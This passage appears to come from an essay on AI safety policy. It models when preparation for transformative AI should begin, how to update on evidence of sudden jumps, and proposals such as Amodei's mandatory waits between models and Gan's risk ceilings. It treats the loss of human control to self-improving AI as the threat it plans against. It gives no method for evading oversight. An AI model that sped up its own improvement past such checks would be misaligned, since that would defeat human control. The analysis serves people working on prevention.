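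*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions. But this covers AI safety spending as a whole, not the part that would help only against an early jump. AI also isn't the only possible catastrophe, and *Catastrophes are complicated* (2015) describes work by the economists Martin and Pindyck showing that society can't decide on protection against one catastrophe at a time. Twenty programmes that each cost 3% of income might all look worthwhile separately, but together they would take 60%.

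Although Hanson thinks a jump is unlikely, he has suggested rules that would make developers liable for the risks of AI that rapidly becomes powerful. The blog post *Foom Liability* (2023) says its writer first saw this as nearly a total ban on AGI. If developers and their insurers agreed with Hanson about the odds, liability should cost them much less than a ban would. But no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability doesn't replace preparation.

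The planner should update these probabilities as evidence comes in. The next table starts from a 10% chance of one step and a 90% chance of ten steps.

| What people observe | Chance of one step afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20 years with no step and no AI | 21% |
| 50 years with no step and no AI | 51% |
| 50 years without AI, when nobody can see the steps | 8% |
| One step that clearly shortens the remaining distance | 0% |
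| Seven advances in 140 years that both views predicted | 5% |

A long period without progress can make transformative AI more likely to arrive soon, so postponing preparation because nothing is happening would be a mistake. If transformative AI takes ten steps, at least one should have come within 50 years. If none has, a single jump becomes more likely, and the chance of arrival in the next decade rises from 0.49% to about 2.5%.

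The last two rows differ because people can disagree about whether an advance counts as a real step towards the threshold. A real step that falls short of the threshold rules out the view that only one step was needed from the start. But Yudkowsky could accept that AI has made many visible gains and still think that the crucial component is missing. If both views predict those gains, the gains don't favour either one, and the only evidence against a jump is that it hasn't happened yet. The steady run of better models since 2023 therefore counts against a jump only to the extent that the models are getting closer to the threshold.

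### Dates and capabilities

Preparation can begin on a set date or when AI reaches a set level of capability. If transformative AI takes ten steps and arrives after 200 years on average, a society that needs ten years to prepare could keep its chance of being late just below 5% by starting in year 98, but it would finish about 90 years early on average. Starting after the seventh step would lower the chance of being late to 1.4%, and the society would finish 50 years early on average.

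The capability plan is also less sensitive to mistakes about speed. If the steps come twice as fast as expected, the chance of being late rises to 8% for a society that waits for the seventh step and to 64% for one that waits for year 98. Planning by date works better only when people can't see the steps or have none to count. If there is only a single step, the only useful plan is to pick a date to start, whether today or later.

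In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a rule that combines the two. A company that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives the aim as letting risk prevention keep up with capabilities.

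Each wait begins when a model is sufficiently more capable, so nobody has to predict when that model will come. But the total delay depends on the size of the steps. If AI research becomes 64 times as capable through six doublings, with a wait of two to three months after each, the waits total 12 to 18 months. Two eightfold jumps would produce the same gain with only four to six months of waiting. If the gain comes in dozens of small steps, each model may differ too little to start a wait, unless the agency measures the gain since the last wait.

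The rule also applies only after a stronger model exists, so it can't provide time to prepare for a single jump that crosses the threshold. It would, however, leave at least two or three months before the new model could help produce another jump.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Häggström calls badly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and no progress happens during the waits, the waits would add only 84 days. The smooth model of AI that speeds up its own research gives a similar result. With a three-month delay for training, software quality reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 33 months. Adding 14 days to each delay raises that to about 35 months. Adding 90 days instead raises it to about 44, a gain of nearly a year, provided that the wait applies to every improvement.

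Anthropic has also postponed a training run from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and will extend it if progress on safety is not good enough by January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

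Another of Amodei's proposals depends entirely on capability. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes it as letting regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Unlike a fixed wait, this block could last indefinitely if the safeguards prove hard to build.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two policies. A rule that fixes how a company divides its computing power makes the dates of new capabilities predictable, but the danger then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If a government instead caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, that productivity determines the length of the delay. A government that also fears being overtaken by a rival wants to limit both the danger and the delay.

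Gan works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which development takes 18 months at full speed and a rival's progress allows at most 12 months of delay. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take at least 17 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The 30 months available, including the delay, are enough only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured how productive it is.

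Gan also finds that a late pause can't make up for exceeding the ceiling earlier. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers safety research that takes computing power from customers without changing when new capabilities arrive. Gan favours doing more of this research early, because early findings protect against every later model. One such schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.
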